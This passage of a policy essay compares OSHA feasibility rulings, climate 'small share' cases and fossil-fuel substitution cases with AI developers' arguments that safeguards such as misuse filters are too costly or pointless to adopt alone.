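In *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), Judge McGowan of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument because a prohibitively expensive standard isn't feasible in the ordinary sense of the word. But a standard could be feasible even if it hurt profits, or put an employer out of business that had "lagged behind the rest of the industry" on safety. McGowan was more concerned about damage to the industry as a whole. For example, if only a few leading firms could comply quickly, OSHA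 might need to allow more time so that they didn't end up with the whole market. OSHA could also consider whether the industry would become unable to compete with imports or substitute products.

In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), the D.C. Circuit turned these examples into a test. OSHA must reasonably estimate the cost of compliance and show a reasonable likelihood that this cost "will not threaten the existence or competitive structure of an industry". OSHA can meet this test even if the standard would be disastrous for some marginal firms.

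The dispute was about a rule that cut the limit for airborne lead from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. Primary smelting, one of the affected industries, consisted of four companies. OSHA estimated that reaching an interim limit of 100 micrograms would cost them between 0.4 and 0.6 cents per pound of lead, and that they could raise their prices by one cent per pound. If they had to absorb the cost, it would take between 1.7% and 15.9% of each company's yearly profit after tax. OSHA didn't estimate the extra cost of getting from 100 micrograms to 50, but the court accepted this because the companies had ten years to do it and could probably pass the cost on.

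Secondary smelters, which recycle scrap, had a stronger complaint. They competed with the primary smelters, faced higher costs and had only five years to reach the final limit. The court thought they might well remain at some disadvantage, but it upheld the rule for them because the disadvantage would probably not destroy their industry. However, it told OSHA to reconsider whether the standard was feasible for a number of other industries.

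### Cotton dust and the rejection of cost-benefit analysis

Cotton dust causes byssinosis, a lung disease. In 1978 OSHA set a limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre for making yarn, with looser limits for weaving and other work. Manufacturers wanted a limit of 500 for yarn, and a union wanted 100. The manufacturers argued that OSHA had to show that the health benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs.

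The US Supreme Court disagreed. It took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done", and concluded that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. OSHA still has to show that the risk is significant. The court also suggested that OSHA might not be able to require five respirators if one would reduce the risk just as much.

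OSHA had found that some marginal employers might shut down but the industry as a whole was not in danger. The court understood this to mean the industry would stay profitable and competitive in the long term, which was enough to uphold the standard. The court didn't decide whether a standard that threatened long-term profitability could also be feasible, so the test's outer limit is still somewhat uncertain.

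Under the British test, a developer could leave out the £30 million filter in the earlier example because it cost 15 times the value of the risk it removed. That ratio wouldn't matter under the American test. The regulator would have to require the filter if the risk was significant, the industry could afford it, and nothing cheaper worked as well. If a precaution was well worth its cost but would ruin the industry, British law would still require it, but section 6(b)(5) probably would not.

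### OSHA's screening figures

As a first screen, OSHA now presumes that an industry can afford a rule that would cost it less than 1% of its revenue and less than 10% of its profits. A rule that would cost more may still be feasible, but OSHA looks more closely at matters such as whether companies can raise prices and how much they compete with imports.

Here is an invented industry, along with one of its weaker members:

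| | Whole industry | One weak company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Yearly profit | $1.6 billion | $1 million |
| Yearly cost of the rule | $120 million | $2 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.6% | 2% |
| Cost as a share of profit | 7.5% | 200% |

The industry passes the test, so OSHA can issue the rule even though the weak company would go from a profit of $1 million to a loss of $1 million. The rule might also let every company raise its prices by 0.6%, since they all face the new cost. If the weak company kept its customers, that would bring in another $600,000 and reduce its loss to $400,000. It would have found it much harder to raise prices if it had adopted the precaution alone.

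The yarn makers in the cotton dust case would have failed the revenue screen. A consultant's study estimated that complying would cost them 1.9% of sales each year, and that one of six types of yarn production would lose money if they couldn't raise prices at all. OSHA still found the standard feasible, partly because it expected prices to rise.

OSHA used the screen again for its 2016 rule on silica, the dust that gave Wardlaw his lung disease in the British foundry case. Industry groups challenged OSHA's findings that employers could meet the new limit and afford to do so. In December 2017 the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule against those challenges. The only successful challenge came from the unions, which persuaded the court that OSHA had not properly explained why it left out protections for workers whose doctors recommend removing them from exposure.

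### How the cost forecasts turned out

A test of affordability depends on cost forecasts, and the companies that must pay usually have the best information. In the cotton dust case, OSHA relied on an estimate by two employees of firms that made dust-control equipment. One of them, Hovan Hocutt, testified that the underlying data were confidential and said, "You can only take my word for the figures." The Supreme Court still let OSHA use the estimate because the agency had nothing better.

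OSHA thought this estimate was too high, partly because it didn't account for cleaner machines that mills would have bought anyway to replace old ones. The manufacturers objected that it was too low, because it assumed looser limits for some operations than OSHA adopted.

In *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, compared OSHA's forecasts with what later happened in selected industries. Complying with the cotton dust standard cost roughly a third of OSHA's forecast. Complying with the standard for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic that causes a rare liver cancer, cost roughly a quarter of the forecast. The Cry Wolf Project (1995), which collects industry predictions about regulation to argue for more of it, describes both standards as far cheaper than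 their opponents had predicted.

The cotton dust standard also worked. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that serious respiratory disease fell from 20% of the textile workforce to about 1%. OSHA had expected that about 13% of yarn workers would still have at least mild byssinosis, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

The costs were low partly because companies look harder for a cheap solution once they have to find one. A study that OSHA considered in the cotton dust rulemaking had predicted that faster new machines would offset some or all of the cost of the controls. The Office of Technology Assessment criticised OSHA for paying too little attention to such new technology.

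These examples are a reason to be sceptical when a developer says that a safeguard is unaffordable, but they don't show that such cost forecasts are always too high. The office examined only some of OSHA's rules, and found that OSHA rarely checked what its rules had cost. AI filters might also differ from dust controls, because attackers adapt to filters.

### How a common rule answers the cost argument

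Congress considered the cost argument when it passed the Act. The Supreme Court quotes a Senate committee's finding that many employers, especially smaller ones, could not make the necessary investment in safety and "survive competitively, unless all are compelled to do so". The committee added that careless employers too often undercut careful ones.

The senators therefore accepted the factual part of the cost argument, but they thought that if an employer's rivals went without a safeguard, the government should make the rivals install it too, rather than let the employer go without it.

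In the earlier example, a developer's filter cost it £40 million of yearly profit in lost customers, £30 million of it to rivals without filters. A rule requiring every supplier to have a filter would remove that £30 million loss. The developer would still lose the other £10 million and pay £20 million for the filter, but its competitors would face similar costs.

Unlike British regulators, OSHA considers finances, but it does so for a whole industry before a rule takes effect. Under both systems, a company can't get a lower standard because its own margins are thin. The burden of proof differs, since a British duty holder has to justify leaving out a precaution, whereas OSHA must first show that its standard is feasible.

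An industry may still oppose a rule that binds all its companies. The cotton and lead producers went to court over rules that applied to all their American competitors, so they can't have been worried only about careful companies losing out to careless ones. They also had to consider imports, substitutes and the cost of the controls.

### What a single employer can still argue

An employer that needs more time to meet a standard can apply for a temporary variance, which lasts up to a year and is renewable twice. The employer must show that it can't get the necessary staff or equipment, or can't finish building work in time. Congress specifically excluded economic hardship as a reason. Instead, it made loans available to small businesses, which helped them pay for the protection without reducing it for their workers.

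The D.C. Circuit explained in the lead case that an employer can also contest an OSHA citation by trying to prove that the required controls don't work for a particular operation. If it succeeds, it must still reduce exposure as far as it can and give workers respirators for the exposure that remains.

Cost is much harder to use as a defence. According to the D.C. Circuit, even an employer that compliance would bankrupt would have to prove that no company in its position could afford to comply, or that its own collapse would wreck the competitive structure of the industry.

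### Foreign competitors

OSHA can't regulate a textile mill in another country, so a foreign manufacturer can skip the dust controls and sell its cloth in America for less. Congress knew about this problem. The Supreme Court quotes one congressman who was "very much disturbed" about adding to American factories' costs when they faced threats from abroad, but who cared more about the workers.

McGowan allowed OSHA to count foreign competition when judging feasibility only if it was serious enough to threaten the industry. In the cotton dust case, OSHA's consultants found that trade agreements limiting textile imports had largely suppressed the effect of small price differences. They also thought competition between cotton and synthetic fibres depended mostly on factors other than price. For lead, OSHA examined world supply and demand and concluded that American smelters could still raise their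 prices.

These findings depended on each industry's circumstances. Without the import limits, the same dust standard might have done the textile industry more harm. The government can sometimes limit such harm by applying its rule to the product as well as the workplace, so that anyone who sells in the country has to meet the same standard.

### Feasibility for a few AI developers

No American regulator applies this test to AI models, but it might work like this. Suppose four developers have a combined revenue of $80 billion a year, and a rule requiring filters against biological misuse would cost them a total of $600 million a year. That is 0.75% of their revenue, which would pass OSHA's first screen. A developer that already has a good filter would add little to the total, because OSHA leaves out money that companies have already spent.

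The profit screen would be less useful if the developers were losing money because of heavy spending on computing, since any cost would then exceed 10% of profit. A better test would be whether the rule changed the industry's long-term prospects, and a cost of 0.75% of revenue probably wouldn't.

Foreign open-weight models make the calculation harder. A rule could cover foreign companies that sell access to their models in the country and businesses that host open-weight models for customers there. It would have much less effect on people who had already downloaded a model and ran it themselves. Suppose the filters drove some customers to such models, costing the four developers another $600 million a year in profit. The total cost would then be $1.2 billion, or 1.5% of revenue. This is above the screen, so the regulator would have to look more closely, but it is still below the 1.9% that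 OSHA considered feasible for yarn.

The regulator would then need evidence about why customers choose one model over another. If most of them care about ability, reliability and support, few will leave because of a filter they rarely notice. But if a rule stopped the four developers from releasing any new model for a year, foreign rivals might catch up or overtake them, which could threaten the competitive position of the whole industry. The test therefore supports requiring filters much more clearly than it supports a long pause that binds only one country's developers.

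The fate of a single company is also harder to ignore when an industry has only a few. If one of four developers failed, the industry would become noticeably more concentrated, so each of them could say that a rule it couldn't afford was infeasible for everyone. McGowan mentions a similar problem with limits on car emissions. The same court had thought that any of the three big American car makers could probably get the limits relaxed if it couldn't meet them, because it was so important to the economy. The companies that had complied would then be worse off than the one that hadn't, since the emission controls made their cars less efficient to run.

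In the car case, the court sought to make sure that all the major producers could meet the limits before they took effect. The same approach would be sensible for AI as long as it didn't give the slowest developer a veto. The lead case offers some protection against this because it lets OSHA set a standard that only the most advanced plants have met, and only in some of their operations, if the others have time to catch up.

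### The developers' own calls for common rules

In 2026, OpenAI asked for harmonised rules and Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation for frontier developers, both making much the same point as the Senate committee. If a company thinks a safeguard is worthwhile but too expensive to adopt alone, it is logical to ask for a rule that binds everyone.

A developer that supports a common rule also accepts that the safeguard would be affordable if its competitors had to pay for it too. It can't then oppose the rule because the safeguard is too expensive in itself, unless the details turn out much more onerous than it expected. Its position on specific, demanding bills is better evidence of its sincerity than a general request for regulation.

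A common rule may take years, however. OSHA's research adviser recommended a stricter cotton dust limit in 1974, OSHA issued the standard in 1978, and litigation over its feasibility lasted until 1981. AI developers, by contrast, release new models every few months. Employers still had duties in the meantime, because an older, weaker dust limit remained in force and the Act generally required them to provide safe working conditions.

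## Climate cases: the defence that one's share is too small

Governments have used a form of the small-effect argument to resist cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They argue that their country produces such a small part of the world's total that a cut would make no noticeable difference to the climate, especially if other countries do nothing. Courts have considered this defence in several cases since 2007 and have mostly rejected it. The courts' reasons matter more here than the results, because some of those reasons depend on how greenhouse gases behave in the atmosphere and may not apply to AI.

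### The Dutch target of 25%

Until 2011 the Netherlands planned to cut its emissions to 30% below their 1990 level by 2020. It then lowered the target to its share of a 20% EU-wide cut. Urgenda, a Dutch sustainability foundation, sued for a larger cut. In 2015 a district court ordered the government to reduce emissions by at least 25%, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019).

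The figure came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In 2007 it published a scenario with a good chance of limiting warming to 2°C, in which developed countries as a group cut their emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020. The Dutch courts enforced only the bottom of that range, 25%. By 2018 the country already expected a cut of about 23%, so the practical gap was fairly small.

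The Dutch government accepted that climate change was dangerous and that it had to help reduce emissions. But it argued that Dutch emissions were minimal by world standards, that the country couldn't solve the problem alone, and that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on global temperature. The Netherlands ranked 34th out of 208 countries for total emissions, although only nine of the 33 countries above it emitted more per person. The government also argued that others would emit what the Dutch saved, but the Court of Appeal rejected this, partly for lack of evidence.

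### Three reasons for rejecting the defence

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands concluded that "no reduction is negligible", partly because of the carbon budget, which is the amount of greenhouse gas that the world can still emit while keeping warming within a chosen limit. Every tonne that a country avoids emitting leaves more of that budget available, whatever other countries do.

Another reason was that each country is responsible for its own share. The UN's climate convention expects all countries to act according to their responsibilities and capabilities. International law treats other kinds of pollution similarly, so if several states pollute a river, each answers for its own discharge. But countries had never agreed on binding shares of the necessary cuts, so the court said judges could enforce only a clear minimum. It accepted 25% as that minimum because a long series of UN climate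 conferences had endorsed the IPCC's range. The government hadn't explained why a rich country with high emissions per person should do less than developed countries as a group.

The court also reasoned that if it accepted the defence, any country could evade its responsibility by pointing to other countries or to its own small share. Ruling out the defence, it found, gave the best chance that all countries would contribute. The Court of Appeal had added that Urgenda couldn't bring every other country before a Dutch court, so nobody would have had an effective remedy.

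The case also involved a conditional offer. The EU had offered to cut its emissions by 20%, or by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments, which they didn't. This resembles Anthropic's distinction between the safeguards it will adopt alone and those it recommends for the whole industry. The Dutch court would not let the government rely on the EU's lower figure, and it treated the EU's statements that a 30% cut was necessary as evidence of what was needed to address the danger.

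A court that took this approach to AI could use a developer's recommendations for the industry as evidence of what the developer itself should do. But it would probably want more than one company's opinion, and governments have nothing like the agreement on AI that the Dutch court relied on in its climate ruling.

### Small steps and drops in the ocean

The Dutch court supported its point about small reductions by citing *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (2007) considered the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The agency argued that Massachusetts could not sue because the refusal contributed too little to the state's loss of coastline. It added that growing emissions in countries such as China and India would probably offset any American cut.

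The court replied that regulators usually deal with large problems a piece at a time, so most challenges to regulatory action would fail if nobody could challenge a decision about a "small incremental step". It added that a domestic cut would slow the growth of global emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere", the same physical point that the Dutch court made.

These passages offer limited support because they concern only whether Massachusetts could bring the case. The court also held that the agency's reasons for refusing to regulate were unlawful, but it did not order the agency to limit emissions. Nor was the share very small, since American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, enough by itself to rank third in the world.

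The court also gave weight to the agency's support for voluntary programmes to reduce emissions. An appeal judge had remarked earlier in the case that the agency would presumably not bother with such programmes if it thought they had no effect. A developer that puts filters on some of its products while claiming that filters make no difference would be open to the same objection.

In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights addressed the "drop in the ocean" argument by name. An association of older Swiss women had complained that their government did too little about climate change. The court found a violation of the right to respect for private and family life by sixteen votes to one, according to its press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). Among other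 failings, Switzerland had not set a carbon budget or otherwise quantified its limits on emissions.

Switzerland pointed to its small share of world emissions and its limited capacity to affect the climate. The European Court of Human Rights answered that a country's duty depends on its own capabilities, not on what any other country does or fails to do. It also said that claimants need not prove that government action would have prevented the harm. It is enough that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect" of changing the outcome or mitigating the harm.

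The second answer would be less useful against an AI developer. A Swiss emissions cut easily passes the real-prospect test because every tonne avoided reduces the harm a little. A developer's filter might fail the test if an attacker already had an equally capable unfiltered model, but it would pass if some attackers were likely to give up or if the other model was worse.

The climate approach also differs from UK safety law, which ignores a company's ability to pay, because it takes capabilities into account. Under it, a wealthy developer would owe more than a poor one. That might help a struggling start-up, but not the leading developers, which are the most likely to say that they can't act alone.

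### The International Court of Justice

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave the General Assembly an advisory opinion on countries' climate duties. The opinion isn't legally binding (JusticeInfo, *Climate justice*, 2025). In the text the United Nations published, the court explained that the risk comes from the sum of all emissions over time, not from any one activity. It said that a country may still have a duty to prevent harm from an activity that is environmentally insignificant by itself, and that it must assess how its activities combine with others.

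The court said that a country can break its duty without anyone showing that the breach caused a particular loss. To get compensation, however, an injured country must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and its loss. Some countries had argued that such a link was impossible to show for climate change, and others that the court should presume one. The court rejected both positions and left causation to be decided case by case.

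### Claims for a particular loss

A small share has been a better defence when claimants want payment for damage to a particular place. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer from Huaraz in Peru, sued the German energy company RWE for part of the cost of flood protection. Huaraz lies below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice melts. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts RWE's share of emissions since the Industrial Revolution at about 0.38%.

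RWE called its share a drop in the ocean. The higher regional court in Hamm disagreed in May 2025. A commentary from the LSE, a London university, says the court found that when many contributors create a risk, a claimant can sue any one of them alone. SpaceDaily quotes the court as saying that a polluter might have to bear costs "in proportion to their share of the emissions". On this reasoning, a polluter with a small share owes less but is still liable. If protecting Huaraz cost €10 million, for example, RWE would owe €38,000.

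Lliuya still lost because, as Clean Energy Wire reports, the court considered the flood risk to his home too low. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that the court assessed this risk over the next thirty years. The court therefore didn't need its remarks about liability to decide the case. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green?* (2025) points out that these remarks don't bind other courts, and that even on the court's reasoning a contribution must be more than negligible.

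The small-share defence was more successful in Australia. Torres Strait Islanders, whose islands are threatened by rising seas, sued the national government in negligence over its emissions targets. In July 2025 Justice Wigney of the Federal Court ruled against them in *Pabai v Commonwealth*. HopgoodGanim's *Turning the tides* gives several grounds for the decision. The first is that negligence law does not cover high-level government policy. Another is that, even if the government had breached a duty, the evidence did not show that the breach had materially contributed to the islanders' losses, because Australia produces a relatively small share of world emissions.

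Australia's small share also seems to have affected what the judge thought reasonable care required. Scimex (2025) reports that the government set targets in 2015, 2019 and 2020 without referring to the best available science, but that the judge did not treat this as a breach, given the country's small contribution. He indicated that existing negligence law bound him and that an appeal court or the legislature would have to change it.

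The islanders appealed. Their *Outline of Submissions* (2026), from May, argues that reasonable care required targets consistent with the best available science, and challenges the ruling on causation. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Respondent's Submissions* (2026), dated 10 July, asks the court to reject all six grounds of appeal. The government accepts that it should do what it can to reduce emissions, so the dispute is about whether it is liable in negligence if it does too little.

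The German and Australian judges also counted different emissions. The Hamm court was willing to consider all of RWE's, including lawful ones, whereas the court in *Pabai* counted only those that resulted from the alleged breach. If a country produces 1% of the world's emissions and should have produced a fifth less, its breach accounts for only 0.2%. Victims of an AI-assisted attack who sued a developer in negligence would face a similar problem, since they would have to show what difference the missing safeguard made. A regulator who required the safeguard in advance would be closer to Urgenda's position.

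### Where the comparison with emissions breaks down

Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, whatever other countries emit. Help with a biological weapon isn't cumulative in this way, because an attacker who already has a complete and correct answer from one model gains little from asking a second.

Suppose ten countries each emit 10 units of greenhouse gas, and each unit causes £1 million of damage. If one country halves its emissions, the damage falls from £100 million to £95 million. The cut would still prevent £5 million of damage even if the other nine doubled their emissions. In the earlier example, by contrast, the five developers' models are all equally useful to an attacker, so perfect filters on four of them would prevent nothing, and adding one to the fifth would prevent the whole attack.

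The Dutch court's physical reason therefore doesn't carry over to this kind of misuse. A single filter really can have a negligible effect.

The climate has thresholds too. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands noted that warming could reach tipping points and cause abrupt change, and saw this as a reason for more caution. Nobody knows exactly where those points are, so each tonne adds a small chance of crossing one. If a tipping point were equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 1,000 units of emissions, each unit would have a one in 1,000 chance of crossing it. An AI developer, by contrast, may know that the threshold has already been crossed, because anyone can download a capable model without safeguards.

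The small-effect argument is weakest for the first developer to release an unprotected model with a dangerous new ability, because that developer creates nearly all of the added risk. The argument becomes stronger for each later developer, provided that the earlier models are as capable as its own.

The fair-share reason applies better to AI developers. Countries have to divide a global budget fairly, which is hard, while a developer's share can simply be protecting its own models. But fairness is a weaker reason to bear a large cost if the effort achieves nothing, so a court might ask for a cheap filter on this ground and hesitate to ask for a very expensive one.

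The last reason, that the defence would excuse every developer, applies as long as the developers could still prevent the harm together. If all five models in the example are closed, their developers could all add filters, and accepting the defence from each one because of the other four would keep the attack possible. If one developer has published its model's weights, people will keep their copies even if all five later agree to act. Rejecting the defence can't undo that release, but it could affect what developers do with the next, more capable generation.

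### Which AI harms add up

Many AI risks don't involve an attacker who shops around, and for those the comparison with emissions is much closer. This is a rough classification:

| Harm | How it grows | What one developer's safeguard does if rivals have none |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice | Adds up user by user | Protects that developer's own users |
| An AI agent deletes a customer's files by mistake | Adds up task by task | Prevents accidents in that developer's products |
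| A model escapes its developer's control | One escape could be catastrophic, but each developer adds its own chance of one | Removes most of the chance that developer adds |
| A criminal uses a model to write scam messages | Adds up victim by victim, but the criminal can change models | Helps if the alternatives are worse or more expensive |
| An attacker wants instructions for a biological weapon | One capable, unprotected model may be enough | Does little against an attacker who will switch |

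In the first two rows, the victims are the developer's own customers, who aren't looking for the harm and won't go to a rival to get it. A developer can't excuse its chatbot's bad medical advice by saying that other chatbots give bad advice too.

Loss of control is easy to misclassify because it has a threshold, in the sense that one escaped model might be enough for a catastrophe. But if a developer prevents its own model from escaping, nobody goes to a rival to arrange an escape there. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 1% chance of such a failure, so the chance of at least one is about 4.9%. If one developer eliminates its risk, the total falls to about 3.9%. The precaution therefore keeps nearly all its value even though the other four have done nothing.

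The small-effect argument therefore holds only if a single model could cause the harm and the people who want it can get it from another supplier. Even for biological weapons, the second condition will be true of some attackers and not others. Someone with patience and technical skill may find an unprotected model and run it, while someone acting on impulse may stop at the first refusal. So although each attacker needs only one model, a filter's effect across many attackers can still be a matter of degree, because it can stop some of them and not others.

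## Fossil fuel cases: the defence that someone else would supply it

Oil and coal companies often argue that if they supplied less fuel, somebody else would supply it instead. This is the closest legal parallel to the small-effect argument. A country that cites its small share of world emissions can admit that a cut would do a little good, whereas a company that relies on substitution claims that its cut would do none, because a competitor would replace the lost supply. That claim is a prediction about a market, so a court can ask for evidence. Courts have reached different answers.

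### The order against Shell

In 2019 the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie and several other organisations sued Shell in The Hague. In May 2021 the district court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The order covered emissions from Shell's own sites, from the energy it buys, and from the rest of its supply chain, which mostly means customers burning its fuel. Shell had to achieve the cut within its own group, but it only had to make a significant effort to reduce its customers' emissions.

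Shell argued that the order would have no effect, or even do harm, because competitors would take the company's place. One of the two answers in the judgment, published in English as *Verdict Climatecase Shell*, is that the argument wouldn't help Shell even if it were true, because the interests at stake were compelling and every reduction leaves more room in the carbon budget. The budget point is weak because it assumes a reduction, and world emissions would stay the same if competitors replaced every barrel.

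The court also said that Shell hadn't shown that competitors would replace every barrel. Shell's examples dated from before the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and its expert report seemed to assume that other oil companies would carry on as usual. The court cited a finding in the UN Environment Programme's Production Gap Report that the world eventually consumes 0.2 to 0.6 fewer barrels of oil for each barrel that producers in one region leave undeveloped.

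Shell also complained that the order would make competition unfair, which is a form of the cost argument. It gave no details, and it had not given a specific answer when the court asked how burdensome the order would be. The judges added that other companies would have to cut their emissions too, and that a company may have to make financial sacrifices when the danger is this serious.

### The 2024 appeal

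The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) set the order aside in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions, and said that more can be expected of Shell than of most companies. But it refused to set a percentage by which Shell must reduce them.

The court saw no sign that Shell was about to break its duty on emissions from its own sites and the energy it buys. Shell already planned to cut these emissions slightly more than Milieudefensie wanted, and had made much of that cut by the end of 2023.

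For customers' emissions, the court found that the 45% figure was a worldwide average that didn't necessarily suit Shell. The experts' figures for oil alone ranged from about 28% to 52%. The court also gave an example of how a cut could backfire. If Shell starts selling gas to a company that used to burn another supplier's coal, Shell's reported emissions rise, but the world's may fall. In the terms used for AI, Shell's own risk would rise while total risk might fall.

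These reasons were enough to dismiss the claim about customers' emissions. The court then considered substitution as a possible additional reason. The law firm Loyens & Loeff describes substitution as central to the ruling, but Shell would have won without it.

### Why resale made the difference

Only about a third of Shell's reported customer emissions come from oil and gas it produces itself. The rest come from fuel it buys from other producers and resells. The district court had left Shell free to choose how to comply, so Shell could have met the target by reselling less. The producers would still have pumped the oil and drivers would still have burned it, and Shell, in the court's words, "would only disappear from the value chain".

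Shell supported this with economist Richard Druce's study of the 2001 bankruptcy of Enron, a large energy trader. Druce found that the collapse affected the spot market for oil for only a few months, which suggested that other traders had quickly taken over Enron's business.

Milieudefensie replied that Shell would be much harder to replace, because its trading arm has tankers, storage terminals and refineries, and lends money to independent producers. The court was not persuaded, because Shell could sell less fuel and still rent its ships and tanks to the sellers that replaced it.

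Milieudefensie's experts also relied on the research behind the figure of 0.2 to 0.6 barrels. The court accepted that limiting production can reduce emissions, but this research was about a limit on production across the United States. It did not show what would happen if one company resold less of the fuel that others had produced. Milieudefensie also argued that an order would make other companies more cautious about investing in oil and gas, but the court dismissed this argument as too speculative.

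The burden of proof, which fell on Milieudefensie, mattered a great deal. Under Dutch law, claimants must have a sufficient interest in the order they seek, so the court compared what would happen with and without the order. It found that Milieudefensie had failed to establish that emissions would fall if Shell resold less fossil fuel. It did not find that other traders would replace all of Shell's sales.

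Shell was less successful when it argued that it has no control over what its customers burn. The court called this too easy, and pointed out that Shell had set targets for its customers' emissions, which made little sense if it had no influence over them. Other courts have also held companies responsible for their customers' emissions. In June 2026, a French court told TotalEnergies to take these emissions into account, according to Euronews' *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions* (2026).

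The Hague judges were more critical of new oil and gas fields. A field is expensive to develop but fairly cheap to run, so its owner has a reason to keep it going for decades and can sell the fuel at a low price. The judges thought it plausible that the world would have to limit the supply of fossil fuels as well as demand, and said that Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with its duty of care. They did not have to decide whether the investments did, because Milieudefensie had asked for a percentage cut in emissions.

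### The Supreme Court appeal and a second lawsuit

Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the case on 22 May 2026. Its lawyers, Fruytier and Cox (2026), summarised Shell's position in *Notes of the Oral Arguments* as "If Shell does not meet the demand, others will." They argued that an order would be effective because Shell decides what energy it sells, so the order would lower the Shell group's emissions. That is true, but it doesn't address the appeal court's objection, which was about global emissions. The lawyers left the detailed argument on this point to a written submission.

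AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Shell told the judges a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive. According to Shell, the Supreme Court will decide whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. The ruling may therefore settle how much substitution by other suppliers matters in law, but not how oil markets work.

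The Advocate General, the court's independent adviser, gives an opinion before the court rules. Roessingh, Hinse and van der Rijt (2026), in *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, expected the opinion between October 2026 and March 2027 and the judgment between April and September 2027. The opinion does not seem to have appeared by early December.

Meanwhile, Milieudefensie has started a second case that tries to avoid the problem with resale. Roessingh and colleagues explain that the group wants to stop Shell from producing oil and gas from any field it decided to develop after 1 January 2022, and from selling such fields. Milieudefensie (2026) says Shell has a share in 700 new fields worldwide. If the court accepted these claims, Shell couldn't comply by handing its business to a competitor. It could still argue that other companies would develop more fields elsewhere, but the research on oil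 suggests that they would replace only part of the lost production.

### Coal leases in Wyoming

Courts have been more sceptical of the substitution argument when reviewing permits for new mines or oil wells. The best-known American example is *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management*, a 2017 decision by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Bureau, which manages federal land, had approved four leases to extend two Wyoming mines that already produced about a fifth of the country's coal supply. The leases covered about two billion tons of coal.

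Federal law required the Bureau to compare the environmental effects of granting and refusing the leases. The Bureau concluded that carbon emissions would be about the same either way, because if it refused, power stations would get the same amount of coal elsewhere, which economists call perfect substitution.

The Tenth Circuit held that the Bureau had no evidence for this assumption and that the assumption was also irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. If two billion tons of coal stay in the ground, coal becomes scarcer and its price tends to rise. Other mines then produce more, but some power companies switch to gas or wind, so the other mines replace only part of the missing coal.

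Suppose an oil company leaves 100 million barrels in the ground. On the UN report's figures, other producers would replace 40 to 80 million of them, and the world would eventually use 20 to 60 million fewer barrels. Substitution would reduce the benefit of the company's sacrifice, but a large part would remain.

The court told the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in place, so the ruling did not stop the mining. The Bureau could have approved the leases again with a better estimate.

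### The Rocky Hill coal mine

In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a New South Wales court refused permission for Rocky Hill, an open-cut coal mine that Gloucester Resources wanted to dig near the Australian town of Gloucester. The company planned to extract 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years, most of it coking coal, which steelmakers use. It argued that if it couldn't open the mine, steelmakers would buy the coal from other mines, which might produce more emissions.

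Chief Judge Brian Preston, who cited *WildEarth Guardians*, found that the company had not proved that other mines would supply the coal instead. Nobody could be sure that a new mine in India or Indonesia, for example, would replace Rocky Hill. He also held, as a matter of principle, that a harmful project doesn't become acceptable just because a hypothetical and uncertain project might do the same harm.

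This principle is narrower than it may appear. Preston was comparing a mine that would certainly cause emissions with an alternative that might never exist, and he didn't have to say what he would have done if the other mine had already been open. He also had other reasons for refusing permission, including damage to the valley's scenery and the local community, so he might have refused it without considering the climate.

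The substitution argument succeeded in an earlier Australian case, *Coast and Country Association of Queensland v Smith* (2016), which concerned the proposed Alpha coal mine. A lower court had found that power stations would burn the same amount of coal from other sources if the mine did not go ahead, so refusing it would not reduce world emissions. The Queensland Court of Appeal let this finding stand. Companies can therefore win a permit case with this argument if the court accepts it as a finding of fact, although the Tenth Circuit called much the same conclusion irrational a year later.

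### Oil at Horse Hill

The question came up in the UK Supreme Court in *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024). The council had given a company permission to extract about 3.3 million tonnes of oil over 20 years at Horse Hill in Surrey. Its environmental assessment covered the emissions from running the site but not those from burning the oil. The court held by three votes to two that leaving those out was unlawful, because everyone agreed that the oil would inevitably be burned.

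Lord Leggatt, who wrote the majority judgment, dealt with substitution briefly. He said that leaving oil in the ground in one place does not cause an equal increase in production elsewhere, and cited the same figure of 0.2 to 0.6 barrels as the Dutch district court. This gives opponents of the substitution defence only limited support, because the appeal was about what the assessment had to include, and the council could still approve the oil wells after assessing the emissions properly.

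Norway's Supreme Court reached a similar result on 13 November 2026. *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the court invalidated the permits for three offshore fields because the government had not considered the emissions from burning their oil and gas abroad. The ministry must reassess the permits, but the fields, two of which are already producing, don't have to shut down.

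### Why the results differed

| Case | What the claimants or the company wanted | Evidence of replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, 2021 | An order to cut emissions by 45% | Older examples and an expert report | Order granted |
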